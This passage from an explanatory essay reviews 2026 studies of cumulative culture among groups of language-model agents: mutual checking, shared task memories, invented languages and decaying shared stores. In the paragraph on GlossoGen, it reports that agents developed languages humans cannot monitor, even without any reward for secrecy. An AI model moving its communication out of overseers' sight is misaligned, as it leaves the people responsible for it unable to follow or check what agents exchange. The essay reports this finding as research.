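Zhuang also removed parts of the process one at a time. The full system averaged 54.8%, but only 37.8% without mutual checking. The four models had averaged about 41.5% beforehand, so learning from unchecked solutions made them worse. This supports Lewis and Laland's point that keeping good knowledge matters more than producing new ideas, although the danger here was copying errors accurately rather than copying inaccurately.

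The group did better than its members did by the other methods, but it only narrowed the gap to individual models with 70 billion parameters or more. A developer who wants a model that is better at mathematics can build a larger one, an option our ancestors didn't have. The models also couldn't refuse to help, because Zhuang's program made them check each other's work and share the results.

Other systems let agents learn from each other with even less cooperation. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) stores records of how agents carried out past tasks, and other agents search the store when they face a similar task. Agents that used the records did better at simulated household and website tasks and needed fewer steps. The agents did not have to coordinate or train together, and those that produced the records gave nothing up, like a toolmaker whose finished tool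 someone else later finds and copies.

AI systems whose agents share knowledge usually add memory at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the sharing contributes. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), groups of agents build up knowledge in an open-ended game world. The comparison group lacks the means to keep knowledge as well as the means to share it, so the researchers say the difference between the groups doesn't show what sharing alone adds.

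*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to showing knowledge that an individual couldn't have produced. Groups of agents invented new languages for communicating under a tight budget and taught them to newcomers, including some models that couldn't construct such a language themselves. The paper concludes only that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. It also finds that agents can develop languages that people can't monitor, even when nothing rewards secrecy. A culture that accumulates among machines could therefore become harder for outsiders to learn from.

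Other experiments test what makes a population start building on its own work. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents had no memory between turns except a shared store of text that constantly decayed. The agents cooperated without being told to, worked out ways to manage the store, and kept rewriting its contents into increasingly elaborate texts. Since each agent would forget everything without the store, maintaining it also served the agent's own work.

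In the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), cumulative development appeared when environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could process and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Without that combination, the societies collapsed or stopped progressing, and larger populations, greater intelligence and more creativity were not enough. If cultures accumulate partly because individuals are limited, more capable agents might have less need to build a culture together.
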